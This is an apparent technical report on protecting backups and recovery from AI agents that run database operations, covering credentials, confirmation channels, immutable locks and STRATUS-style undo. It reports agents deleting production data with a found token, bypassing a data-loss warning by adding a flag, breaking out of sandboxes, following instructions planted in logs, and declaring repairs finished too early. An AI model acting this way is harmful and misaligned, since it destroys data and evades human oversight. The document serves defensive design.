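These rules achieve little if the agent's credentials permit every action. Credentials for recovery work should be short-lived and tied to one task and one environment, and the work needs three separate identities. The diagnosis identity can read logs, metrics, settings and the list of backups. The repair identity can do what the table allows an agent to do in production. The backup administration identity can change retention and delete copies, so only people should hold it. Making backups immutable and requiring more than one person to delete a copy add further protection.

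Diagnosis needs to run under its own identity because it involves reading the most text from outside. An attacker can plant instructions in a log by putting them in a web request, and Zhao and colleagues advise treating such records as untrusted input. If the diagnosis identity has only read access, an agent that follows a planted instruction cannot delete anything.

Zhao and colleagues also recommend keeping credentials out of the text given to the model. A separate program, called a broker, can hold them. The agent requests a specific action on a named database for a specific incident. The broker checks the request against the rules, obtains a token that permits only that action for perhaps 15 minutes, makes the call and records it. If the agent has confused staging with production, the call fails with an error message.

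A short token lifetime mainly stops a forgotten token, like the one the PocketOS agent found in a file, from working later. It does little against a quick mistake. The PocketOS agent's deletion took nine seconds, so the protection there has to come from the token's narrow scope. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that this Anthropic model is now less prone to break out of a sandbox, or isolated test environment. A company still cannot assume that an agent will use only the keys it was given, so the list of what the agent can do should include everything allowed by any key it can reach.

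### Warnings that the caller can acknowledge

Many tools try to prevent accidents by warning the user and asking for confirmation. This works on people who stop to think, but an agent can supply the confirmation itself. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who leads the engineering team behind Prisma, explains how this happened with Prisma, a tool developers use to manage databases.

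Older versions of Prisma asked a person at the keyboard to confirm a destructive change. When a program ran the command, nobody could answer, so the tool stopped and printed an error. The error message included a way to bypass it: "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent that is trying to make the command succeed will probably add the flag. Using the flag meant accepting any data loss the command caused, without a list of what would be lost. In one case Madden describes, a request to change a single field ended with 87 tables dropped, because a settings file pointed at the production database and the tool did not check for this.

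Prisma later made its tool block the most destructive commands from agents until a human consents. This works only if the tool recognises that the caller is an agent. Version 8 has no command for resetting a database. It stops any change that would destroy data and lists the exact operations, such as dropping a particular column. Each database also carries a marker of its current version, and Prisma won't run a planned change if the marker differs from the version the change was written for. This would stop many changes aimed at the wrong database.

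Madden is promoting version 8, so the claims about it deserve more caution than the admissions about earlier versions. The new tool still has a flag, -y, that accepts the listed operations, and nothing in Madden's description prevents an agent from reading the list and adding the flag. Limiting the damage to the listed operations is an improvement, but the caller that receives the warning is still the one that acknowledges it. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has the database password from connecting directly and running anything. To address this, Prisma plans a service that takes a backup and then makes the changes itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs the password.

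Confirmation protects against an agent only if it must come through a channel the agent cannot write to. For example, an engineer can approve in a signed-in browser session, and the broker can check that the approval is for the same operation and target before it acts. An optional mode in POLAR is weaker because it searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent, so a "yes" to an earlier question could satisfy it. Kang and colleagues say they have not validated the search.

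### Approval against the clock

Waiting for a person's approval can delay recovery past the RTO. Suppose a service has an RTO of 60 minutes and everything except approval takes 25, which leaves 35 minutes for approval. During the day, approval takes 20 minutes and the service is back after 45. At night, an engineer has to wake up, log in and read the evidence, which takes 50 minutes, so the service is back after 75. Requiring several approvals can cause recovery to miss the RTO even during the day, since three approvals at 12 minutes each take 36 minutes.

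The company can often meet the target at night and still require approval. Suppose diagnosis, a snapshot and a restore to a new instance take 18 of the 25 minutes, and switching traffic and checking the result take the other seven. If the system wakes the engineer when the alarm starts, the agent can do the first 18 minutes of work in the meantime, because all of it is read-only or reversible. The engineer approves only the switch, 50 minutes after the alarm starts, and the service is back after 57 minutes.

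That leaves three minutes to spare, so some companies will want to let an agent start failover without human approval. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* warns that recovery that relies only on people scales poorly, and recommends setting an RTO for each kind of failure. AWS wrote this about restoring agents themselves, but the same reasoning suggests setting approval rules for each kind of failure, and perhaps for each time of day.

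The class of action should matter more than the hour, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that an outage costs $1,000 a minute. Skipping the 50-minute wait then saves $50,000 if the agent is right, but a needless failover adds $30,000 of disruption if it is wrong. Advance approval therefore pays as long as the agent is wrong in fewer than five cases out of eight. For a restore in place that could destroy $2 million worth of data, it pays only if the agent is wrong in fewer than about one case in 41. These thresholds assume that the engineer would have caught every mistake. Applying them also requires the agent's error rate, which nobody can look up, because Zhao and colleagues found no controlled production results for any of the language-model systems they audited.

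### Approving reversible steps in advance

Even at the highest level of authority in the scale that Zhao and colleagues use, the agent may detect a problem, investigate it and take only reversible actions that people have approved beforehand. People write the policy and review the exceptions, and the system needs a trial on a small part of the service, a check that each action worked and a switch that stops everything. Zhao and colleagues advise starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. A restart fits that description better than a failover, which should be rare.

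The best production evidence found comes from Narya, a system that predates language-model agents. It predicted failures and moved or otherwise protected virtual machines using a small set of permitted actions, and its operators measured the results over fifteen months. The results support narrow automation in general, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that interprets logs, because such an agent can pick a permitted action for a bad reason.

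*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also provides direct evidence against rules written in advance. It compared people who wrote rules for an agent with people who answered prompts while the agent worked. In the first sample, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the prompts did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and the plausible range is about 10 to 40 points, but a company should not assume that a policy is safer because someone thought about it beforehand.

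A recovery policy can avoid some likely errors if it allows only listed actions and engineers add an action to the list only after someone has tried undoing it. No experiment here has tested whether engineers who work this way write better rules. A single wrong entry could still have serious consequences, because the agent would act on it immediately, at any hour.

An agent can also combine permitted actions to do something nobody permitted. For example, it could restore a backup to a new instance, which the table allows, and then change a route so that outsiders can reach it. The agent has then in effect exported the whole database without using the export tool. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. If nobody will review the actions,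 the rules have to cover the combination, for instance by barring the agent from changing routes to instances it created.

### Approval without reading

Approving every step by hand also has a weakness, because people stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

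People who are prompted also approve many overreaching actions. In the study of user-written rules, participants who decided as the agent worked approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40%. If on-call engineers approved them at the same rate, a 50-minute wait would prevent only 60% of the losses it was meant to prevent. A long record of approvals also does not show that an agent should be given more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

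One reply is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several ways that existing tools do this. Some group related actions into one decision, some ask once for a whole plan, and some let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only before it acts outside. Gyawali and colleagues propose that a program skip a call that needs approval, carry on with whatever does not depend on it, and ask only when nothing else is left to do. They expect this to reduce four prompts to one in a data analysis task. Approving the table's reversible actions in advance also reduces the number of prompts, and leaves the engineer with the few requests that deserve attention.

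Fewer prompts help only if each one contains the information the engineer needs to decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action. For an in-place restore, the prompt would show the database's name and environment, the number of newer records the restore would erase, and whether a fresh snapshot exists. The broker should fetch these facts directly from the systems, because the agent's summary would repeat any mistake the agent had made.

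A company can also measure whether reviewers check requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the system blocks from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them. If engineers approve eight out of 20 planted mistakes, the agent has more freedom in practice than the policy gives it. The company should then make the action easier to undo or stop letting the agent start it, since reviewers would probably approve an additional prompt without reading it too.

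## Keeping backup copies out of the agent's reach

Reviewers sometimes approve requests without reading them, and permission policies can contain errors. A company therefore needs at least one backup that would survive even if an agent used all its permissions in the worst possible way. This means the agent must not hold, or be able to obtain, any credential that would let it delete the last good copy or make that copy expire sooner.

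The credentials an agent can obtain include any key in a file it can read, like the token in the PocketOS case, and any role it can grant itself. The last good copy is the newest one made before the damage, and it may be weeks older than the newest backup. An agent can make that copy unusable without deleting it directly, by reducing its retention period, destroying its encryption key, creating enough newer copies to displace it or closing the account that holds it.

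An agent could also stop new backups, leaving the last good copy to age until a clean-up job deletes it. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026) describes attackers who cannot reach the existing copies, so they deliberately interfere with the backup process and wait until those copies are too old to be useful. An agent could stop backups by accident, for instance by removing a permission that looked unused.

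Druva, which sells backups kept outside the customer's own systems, writes that if one identity can reach both production and the backup controls, the company's real RPO is zero. Druva has the term backwards, since an RPO of zero means losing no data, but it is right that such a company has no limit on what it can lose.

### Protection inside the production account

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a service reject requests to delete a resource. It stops a careless command, but as Grigorev noted, users can switch it off from the command line, and an agent that reads the error message may do that next. Google Cloud offers a similar protection for whole projects, called a lien.

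Alexey Grigorev's readers suggested two more settings after the DataTalks.Club loss. One keeps a database's automatic backups when someone deletes the database, and the other takes a final snapshot before the deletion. Both settings are in the Terraform files, so an agent that can edit those files can turn them off.

Soft delete keeps a backup recoverable even after a delete command has gone through. In *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) adds that no customer account should be able to delete anything from the area that holds soft-deleted data. Otherwise, an agent clearing space could delete a backup and then permanently delete the soft-deleted copy.

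Versioned storage keeps the old version of a file when someone overwrites or deletes it. In Amazon's S3 storage service, an ordinary delete request only adds a marker that hides the file, according to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*. S3 reports success, so an agent would reasonably tell its user that the backup is gone when it is still there. A delete request that names a version permanently removes that version unless it is locked. Versioning therefore protects backups from overwriting and ordinary deletion, but an agent with permission to delete versions could still list and delete them to free up space.

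Many snapshots store only the blocks that have changed from the original data. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that these snapshots are often unusable if the original is lost, so they recommend that copies meant for recovery from an attack not depend on anything in production.

### How long the undo window needs to be

Suppose an agent deletes a volume on Friday at 18:00 and nobody notices until Monday at 09:00, 63 hours later. A 48-hour window for undoing deletions, like the one Railway introduced, would have closed 15 hours earlier. A 72-hour window would leave nine hours to find someone who can reverse the deletion. Over a long Easter weekend, from Thursday at 18:00 to Tuesday at 09:00, the gap is 111 hours, so even 72 hours would be too short.

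The soft-delete window has to cover the time needed to detect a deletion and respond to it. Microsoft lets Azure Backup customers choose a window of 14 to 180 days, and even the minimum is at least three times as long as the Easter case required. Customers can also permanently enable soft delete for a vault, which is a container for backups. If they don't, an administrator can shorten the window before deleting anything.

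Even 180 days is too short for data that people open once a year, such as tax records. The NCSC warns that soft delete fails if nobody notices the deletion until the retention period has ended, and asks owners to monitor their backups. It also suggests delaying deletions and sending an immediate alert that would get through even if the company's own systems were down. An alert on Friday at 18:01 would cut the detection time from 63 hours to however long the person on call takes to read it.

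### A separate account or another provider

The measures described so far protect a copy from a mistaken command, but the production account's administrators can still remove them, and so can an agent with an administrator's permissions. The next step is to put a copy where production credentials do not work.

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend managing backup settings centrally, apart from the systems that use the data, so that a server cannot change its own backup settings. In a cloud, this usually means a second account with separate logins. The production account can add copies to the second account but cannot delete them or change how long they are kept. It is safer for the backup account to fetch the copies itself, because production then needs no credentials there.

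A separate account does not stop an agent in production from interrupting future copies. For example, when AWS copies certain server images into one of its protected vaults, it briefly shares them with an account that AWS owns. If a customer's security automation detects this sharing as unexpected and revokes it, the copy fails with a permission error, so AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* recommends exempting the backup service. An agent asked to tidy up permissions could cause the same failure, even if no one had written a rule to revoke the sharing. The backup account should therefore raise its own alarm if, say, no new copy has arrived for 26 hours.

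Separate accounts also don't protect the backups from anyone who controls both. A company's cloud accounts normally belong to one organisation with a management account above them, and an agent with access to that account may be able to reach the backups. A copy with another provider avoids this and also survives a billing dispute or a mistake by the first provider. It costs more to transfer, and it usually has to be in a portable format because one cloud's database snapshots will not load in another. It also takes longer to restore. At 100 megabytes a second, 20 terabytes take almost 56 hours, so few companies could rely on this copy to meet their RTO.

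### Locks that administrators cannot lift

No account can delete an immutable backup before a set date, so its safety does not depend on keeping the agent away from the account. S3 Object Lock provides this protection for files in S3. It has two modes, and the difference between them matters a great deal for agents.

In governance mode, most users cannot delete a locked version, but anyone with a bypass permission can if the request includes a header (an extra line of instructions) to override the lock. The AWS web console includes this header by default. An agent using the command line would have to add it, just as Prisma's users had to add a flag to accept data loss. Governance mode therefore meets the requirement only if the agent cannot obtain the bypass permission.

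In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten its lock, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. The one exception AWS names is closing the account. An agent that can close accounts can therefore still destroy the backups in them, so a company should keep that power in the management account, where no agent works.

S3 also offers a legal hold, which has no end date and keeps a version until someone removes the hold. The same permission covers placing and removing a hold, so a legal hold does not protect a backup from an agent that has that permission.

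Another weakness of an ordinary lock is that it counts from the day of the backup. If backups stopped 25 days ago and the lock lasts 30 days, the last good copy is protected for only five more days. S3's variable retention addresses this with an event hold. While the hold is on, S3 keeps moving the lock's end date forward so that 30 days always remain, and the countdown starts only when someone releases the hold. A company could release the hold on each old copy only after checking that a newer good one exists. Even if an agent released every hold by mistake, people would have 30 days to respond. But if someone forgets to release a hold, the company keeps storing and paying for that copy indefinitely.

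AWS's logically air-gapped vault stores backups in an account that AWS owns, always under a compliance lock, and keeps each one for at least seven days. Despite the name, the vault is not physically separated from the network. If someone closes the customer's account, AWS keeps the backups available for a limited period, during which a group of people approved in advance can still restore them. This largely protects the backups against account closure, which compliance mode in S3 does not do.

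Google Cloud's backup vaults work similarly, storing data in a project that Google manages and the customer's users cannot see. The customer sets a minimum retention of up to 99 years, and until it has passed, neither the customer nor Google can delete a backup. But if the vault's minimum is three days and the backup plan keeps copies for seven, anyone with permission can delete a copy from the fourth day onward, unless the customer chose, when creating the vault, to lock copies for the plan's full period. Google's server for connecting AI agents has an access level that permits deleting backups, and the lock limits what an agent with that access can delete.

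Customers make an Azure backup vault immutable in two steps, by turning on immutability and then locking the setting. Microsoft's *Manage Azure Backup Immutable vault operations*, written for the Azure service in China, gives an example in which immutability blocks a cut in daily retention from 35 to 30 days but allows an increase to 40. Until someone locks the setting, however, a person with ordinary backup permissions can switch immutability off. If a customer stops backing up a machine but keeps its existing backups under the old policy, Azure retains the latest restore point, and the latest one in the vault, until someone deletes them by hand. This prevents all the backups from expiring after new ones stop, but it won't help if the latest copy already contains the damage.

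Database makers have begun to sell locked backups specifically as protection against agents. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) argues that an agent needs broad authority to be useful, so a backup that the same roles control cannot be the last resort. Snowflake says that no user, role, agent or account administrator can delete its locked backups. Snowflake is describing its own product, but the reasoning applies to any database. Because the backups are part of Snowflake's platform, a company that lost access to the platform would still need a copy elsewhere.

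### What locked copies cost

The usual objection to long retention is the storage bill. Suppose a company has 20 terabytes of data, of which 2%, or 0.4 terabytes, changes each day. It keeps one full copy and then a daily increment of only the changes. Over 30 days it stores the full copy and 29 increments, or 20 + 29 × 0.4 = 31.6 terabytes. Over 90 days it stores 20 + 89 × 0.4 = 55.6 terabytes. The last column assumes a price of $20 per terabyte a month.

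| Retention | Full copy and daily increments | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 22.4 TB | $448 |
| 30 days | 31.6 TB | $632 |
| 90 days | 55.6 TB | $1,112 |
| 365 days | 165.6 TB | $3,312 |

Extending retention from 30 to 90 days therefore raises the bill by about three-quarters, or $480 a month. A second locked copy in another account or region doubles each figure.

These figures are minimums, because an increment can't be restored without the full copy it builds on. If the company starts a new full copy every 30 days, it has to keep the old one until the last increment that depends on it expires. Just before then, it stores two complete sets, or about 63 terabytes. Some services avoid this by tracking which blocks each restore point still needs.

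A lock also means the company must keep paying to store the results of an agent's mistakes. If an agent rewrites every record one night, that day's increment is 20 terabytes instead of 0.4, and the 30-day total rises to 51.2 terabytes. Nobody can delete the extra data until the lock expires. At $20 a terabyte, the extra storage costs about $390 a month, which is cheap compared with losing the database. The sudden jump in size is also a useful warning that something has gone wrong.

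Chandramouli and Hibbard also recommend deleting obsolete snapshots, because each extra copy could leak. It is better to let snapshots expire on a date set in advance than to give an agent permission to delete them, though companies may be tempted to do so because the job is dull and looks safe.

### Damaged data and mistaken locks

A lock preserves whatever the backup contains, including data that was already wrong. If an agent starts writing wrong prices into a table and nobody notices for 40 days, a company that keeps daily backups for 30 days will have only damaged copies. With 90 days of retention, it would still have 50 days of clean copies. Longer retention is the main defence, but people still have to work out which copies are clean.

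The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number, so that a burst of bad copies cannot push out the good ones. For example, it suggests keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. Monthly copies take up much less space than a year of daily ones if the same records, such as stock levels, change every day, because a monthly copy stores each record once instead of 30 times. They save little space if the changes are mostly new records.

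A more serious objection is that nobody can lift a lock set by mistake. If someone locks a 20-terabyte copy for ten years instead of ten days, the company owes $48,000 in storage at the same price, and in S3's compliance mode the only way to delete the copy early is to close the account. An agent with permission to set locks could make this mistake by entering one wrong number. S3 lets customers set minimum and maximum lock periods, and a company should do so before letting any program create locks.

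The providers differ in how far they let customers correct retention settings before a lock becomes permanent. AWS suggests testing a retention period in governance mode before using compliance mode. Microsoft lets customers run a vault with immutability on but unlocked for as long as they like. Google lets customers choose a future date for the lock, and until then they can shorten the minimum retention period or cancel the lock. In AWS's example of an air-gapped vault, the creation and lock times match to the millisecond, so this type of vault appears to have no trial period.

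According to Google Cloud, a change to a vault's minimum retention affects only backups made afterwards, so raising the minimum after finding damage does not protect the last good copy for any longer. An engineer using S3, however, can extend the lock on an existing copy.

### Erasing personal data

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation often give people the right to have their data erased, but a company cannot erase data from a locked backup until the lock expires. A common approach is to erase the person's data from live systems immediately, let the locked copies expire, and keep a list of erasures to apply again after any restore. The list should contain only identifiers, and the company has to store it outside the database. Otherwise, restoring last month's database would bring back the records of customers erased since then, along with an old list that doesn't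 include them.

Another way to erase a person's data on request is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key, which works even on locked copies. But anyone who can destroy a key can make part of a backup unreadable before the lock expires, which the lock was supposed to prevent. Destroying keys therefore needs the same protection as deleting a backup, and an agent that handles privacy requests should only be able to request a key's destruction.

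Both answers are easier to defend if the lock lasts 30 days rather than several years. Whether a regulator would accept either depends on the country and the data, so the lawyers should choose the lock's length before anyone sets it.

### Deletion that takes two people

Companies that cannot lock everything, perhaps because their data changes too fast or because they must be able to delete it early, can still require a second person to approve risky changes. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* lists what a single administrator of an Azure vault can do immediately without this approval, including shortening the soft delete window, stopping backups and deleting their data, and removing immutability that nobody has locked.

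Azure protects backups with a Resource Guard, an object separate from the vault and owned by someone other than the backup administrator. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes the procedure. A backup administrator who wants to delete protected data asks the guard's owner, usually a security administrator, for a temporary role on the guard. Azure refuses the deletion unless the backup administrator has permission on both the vault and the guard. The owner withdraws the role afterwards.

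The role covers other critical operations besides the one the two people discussed. While it is active, an agent working under the backup administrator's identity could delete other backups too. The company should therefore grant the role for minutes rather than days, and only to an identity that no agent uses. The broader Contributor role would also let its holder delete the guard.

Customers can also weaken the arrangement by exempting the deletion of backup data, shorter retention or the disabling of immutability from the guard, though it always covers switching off soft delete and removing the guard's own protection. Another weakness is putting the guard in the same subscription as the vault. Microsoft rates this as the least isolated option and a separate tenant, which has its own directory of users, as the most isolated. The guard protects only backups in the vault, so it does not stop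 an agent from deleting the live database.

Adding a second reviewer prevents fewer mistakes than one might hope. In the earlier study of permission rules, people who answered prompts approved 40% of overreaching actions. If two reviewers each made that mistake independently, they would still approve 16% of bad requests, and more if the second reviewer trusted the first. Requests to delete backups should be rare enough to get more attention than routine prompts. An assistant agent that can operate a reviewer's signed-in browser can approve the request itself, so approvals should come from a separate device.

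The NCSC sets a stricter rule that no customer account may make destructive requests. The rule explicitly covers administrators, monitoring connections and backup agents (the small programs that copy data). An exceptional deletion has to go through a channel that the customer and the backup service agreed beforehand, such as a phone call with a password. The rule's wording covers any machine identity, so it would also apply to AI agents.

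### Separately held encryption keys

Locking a backup does not help if its encryption key is gone. If a company keeps its backups in a separate account but leaves the key in production, an agent that controls the key can still make the backups unusable. It can stop both new copies and restores just by changing the rules on who may use the key.

AWS recommends using an encryption key that it owns and manages for its air-gapped vault, because no customer credential can delete that key. If a company's policies require its own key, AWS advises keeping it in another account, within a second organisation used only for recovery. Companies have to choose the key when they create the vault, because AWS doesn't let them change it later.

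If the provider holds the key, the customer depends on the provider, which some regulated companies will not accept. The NCSC suggests that services also offer a paper copy of the master key, as text or a QR code, which the customer can put in a safe. No agent can reach that copy, but someone has to keep track of where it is.

### Keeping the way back in

A backup that is safe from deletion is still useless if the company can't reach it. AWS's announcement of multi-party approval describes how this can happen. If an intruder takes over the root login of the backup account, the backups remain safe in their vault, but the company loses access to them and has to go through customer support. PocketOS was similarly unable to reach its data for about two days while the data still existed at Railway.

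An agent could block access to the backups without touching them, by removing recovery accounts, spare roles or approval groups. These are idle almost all the time, so an agent looking for unused resources could easily choose to remove them. Like the backups themselves, they have to be outside the agent's credential scope.

AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes a second organisation with its own logins, set up before anything goes wrong. The customer appoints a team of trusted people there and links it to the vault. In an emergency, a recovery account requests access and AWS emails the team. If enough members approve, AWS creates an access point in the recovery account. The account can use the access point to view and restore the vault's backups, but the access point holds no data that anyone could change or delete. The vault's owner cannot unlink the team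 without the team's approval.

The AWS approval team controls access for restoring, whereas Azure's guard mainly controls deletion. AWS has less need for a deletion vote here because the compliance lock prevents early deletion even if people approve it. AWS stores every approval team in its Northern Virginia region, so a company preparing for the loss of that region needs another way to access the vault, such as sharing it with a recovery account beforehand.

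Requiring a second person to approve restores protects against data theft, since a restored backup is a full copy of the company's records, but it slows recovery. Microsoft's documentation for China lists restores among the actions that need this approval. A company can get much of the same protection without the delay by limiting where backups can be restored. Google lets customers permanently restrict a vault to restores within the same project or organisation, so neither an agent nor an intruder can restore the data to an outside account.

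### What official texts require

The most binding rule is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 12(3) requires firms that restore backups on their own systems to use systems "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT system" and to protect them against unauthorised access and corruption. Article 12(7) requires firms to check the data's integrity after a recovery.

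The law does not define "source system", and the EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, was asked whether it means production or the place where the backups are kept. EIOPA answered in *DORA038* that the systems used for restoring must not be directly connected with "the main one", which suggests production. The legal paragraph therefore mostly covers where a firm restores, and barely covers who may delete the backups. An agent with valid credentials is arguably authorised, so a firm could follow the wording and still let one agent delete every copy.

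The American text is more specific about credentials, but it is only guidance. The storage guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, first appeared as NIST (2020), and Chandramouli and Hibbard's revision is a draft from July 2026. For sensitive data, the draft recommends keeping ordinary IT staff away from the copies meant for recovery from an attack and giving access only to one person or a very small group, with credentials they use for nothing else. It also recommends storing these copies off-site and limiting service accounts, such as those of monitoring tools, to read-only access. By that standard, an operations agent should have no direct access to the most protected copies.

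The NCSC's November 2024 principles are also guidance. They come closest to the requirement for agents because they cover machine identities, encryption keys and lost access as well as deletion. They also recommend alerts for any attempt, successful or not, at mass deletion, stopping backups or changing retention. For a company with agents, a refused deletion is worth investigating the same day because the agent may try something else.

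Most of these rules were written for ransomware or the loss of a site. Separation protects against an agent's mistakes as well as against thieves, because it does not depend on what the person or program intended. Detection is less effective against an agent's mistakes. Ransomware often leaves signs such as encrypted files or logins from strange places, whereas an agent's deletion looks in the logs like ordinary work by a valid user, as Druva notes.

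### What an agent can safely have

An agent can still do much of the work within these limits. It can read the list of backups, with their ages, sizes and test results, and report, for example, that last night's copy is missing or ten times its usual size. It doesn't need access to the backups' contents for this, which are as sensitive as the production data.

The agent can also restore a backup to an isolated environment. AWS supports this by letting a company share an air-gapped vault with another account, which can view and restore the backups but cannot copy them to another vault. The company can run the agent in that second account, with no network route to production or the internet and a limit on how much it may restore. If the agent picks the wrong backup there, it wastes only some time and storage. Chandramouli and Hibbard also recommend restoring to an isolated staging system and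 not connecting the protected copies directly to any server.

Isolation also helps against planted instructions, which can be in a restored database as well as in a log. An agent without outbound network access cannot send the data anywhere, even if it follows those instructions.

A company could let the agent extend the locks on the locked copies but give it no other power over them. In S3's compliance mode, a user with permission to set retention can lengthen a lock but never shorten it. An agent that suspects damage at 03:00 could add 14 days to the lock on every recent copy, up to a maximum set in the storage policy, and then wake someone. A false alarm would cost the company two more weeks of storage.

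## Running a recovery so that it can be undone

A locked backup gives a company something to restore, but restoring it can also cause damage. In October 2024, GitHub's DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, developed a fault at one site after a database migration. Attempts to recover the database caused further failures. Customers first noticed problems about eleven and a half hours after the original fault, while engineers were still working on the repair. An agent could make the same kind of mistake faster, so it needs to carry out recovery in an order that leaves the company no worse off than before if a step fails.

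### The order of the steps

Suppose an agent handles the retailer's second outage, in which a clean-up script deleted the orders table at 14:10:00. The agent first stops the script and pauses the shop. It then takes a snapshot of the damaged database and saves a copy of the change log. The damaged database still holds the payments and accounts created since the deletion, and without the snapshot the company could lose those records too if the restore failed.

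The agent then records the starting point: which server is the primary, where the shop sends its traffic, which settings are in force, how many rows each table has and which alerts are active. People need this record to restore the old route and to compare later row counts with the original ones. The recovery tool should save it outside the text the model is working from, because a long incident can push early details out of that text.

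Next, the agent restores the backup to a new instance beside the original. This takes 156 minutes, the same as overwriting the original, and needs another 500 gigabytes of disk, or about $50 a month at $100 a terabyte. If the agent chooses a bad backup, the company loses only time. If the agent had overwritten the original, it would have destroyed the undamaged tables as well.

The agent then has to check the new database by confirming that the last order before 14:10:00 is there, comparing row counts, placing a test order, restarting the database and testing again. Agents often stop checking too early. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent program on 20 repair tasks in live applications, 12 of them with more than one fault. After an agent declared that it had finished, the researchers kept traffic running for three minutes, restarted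 the affected service or triggered the fault again, and looked for changes outside the permitted scope.

In 1,638 runs the agent took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of them passed. In 340 of the failures, the service had not recovered when the agent stopped, for instance because a queue was still draining or the fault had left duplicate records. In another 329, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something it had already fixed. When the agent changed nothing more after the full repair, 70% of runs passed, compared with 53% when it made further changes. The company could therefore withdraw the agent's write access once the agent declares the repair complete, and let the checks run without the agent.

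Someone other than the repairing agent should also write the checks. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate model role turns a person's description of a healthy application into test programs before the application goes live. The role that later repairs incidents cannot redefine those tests to declare success early. The system resolved recurring faults 52% faster because it remembered past repairs, so that result is not evidence for the separate checks.

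Once the checks pass, the agent makes the old database read-only and then points the shop at the new one. Switching back then gets harder every minute, because new orders are stored only in the new database. At 12 orders a minute, there are 360 of them after half an hour. The retailer could let the agent switch back without approval for the first five minutes, when up to about 60 orders would be affected, and leave the decision to a person after that.

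The old database then stays intact and disconnected for longer than the company usually takes to discover damage. An agent that deletes it the same evening to save $50 a month also deletes the only untouched record of what happened. When the holding period ends, a different identity should delete the database after checking that nothing still uses it. AWS had an outage of more than 14 hours in 2025 after a clean-up program deleted something old that was still in use.

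### How STRATUS reverses a failed repair

These steps suit one large restore, but most repairs are smaller, and an agent may try several before one works. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reverses each failed attempt before starting the next. Researchers at the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM built it for applications on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines and keeps adjusting them to match a written specification.

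STRATUS has four agents. The detection agent watches logs and measurements for failures, and the diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. Both have read-only access. The repair agent plans a fix and carries it out, and the undo agent reverses the changes if the fix fails. An ordinary program with fixed rules determines which agent runs next. A lock lets only one agent make changes at a time, and each attempt can contain at most 20 commands, which limits how long the agent holds the lock and how much there is to reverse.

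STRATUS records each change and the earlier state of the affected resource on a stack, a list from which the last entry comes off first. In one example, the repair agent deletes a pod (a small group of running programs) and then changes the settings of one service twice. The undo agent restores the settings from before the second change, then those from before the first, and then the pod. In the opposite order, it would finish by restoring the settings from between the two changes, leaving the first change in place. Chen and colleagues concede that the undo agent, which only works down the stack, is arguably not intelligent, but that is an advantage in this job. If an action can't be undone, STRATUS refuses it or substitutes one that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

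To decide whether an attempt has failed, STRATUS calculates the severity μ of a state *s*:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of violated service agreements, such as a promised response time, and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, for example, four alerts, one violated agreement and two unhealthy machines give a severity of 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. A complete crash counts as infinite severity. The attempt stands if the system has not crashed and severity is no higher than it was at the start. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the whole attempt.

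In an accepted attempt from the paper, severity starts at 12. The repair agent stops a machine from taking new work, moves its programs elsewhere and adjusts the number of running copies. Severity rises to 18 during these steps but ends at 9, so the changes stay in place. In a rejected attempt, severity starts at 15. The agent shuts a service down, installs a faulty version and starts three copies of it, and severity rises to 24 and then 30. Because 30 is higher than 15, the undo agent restores the earlier version, and severity returns to 15.

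Chen and colleagues call this rule "Transactional No-Regression" and prove that severity, measured between attempts, never exceeds its initial value. The proof takes each attempt in turn. Reading does not change the system, an accepted attempt leaves severity no higher than before, and a rejected attempt leaves the system as it was.

The STRATUS tests used AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures that includes 13 repair problems. All the results below come from tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

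| System | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Next best, AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 223 seconds | $0.21 |
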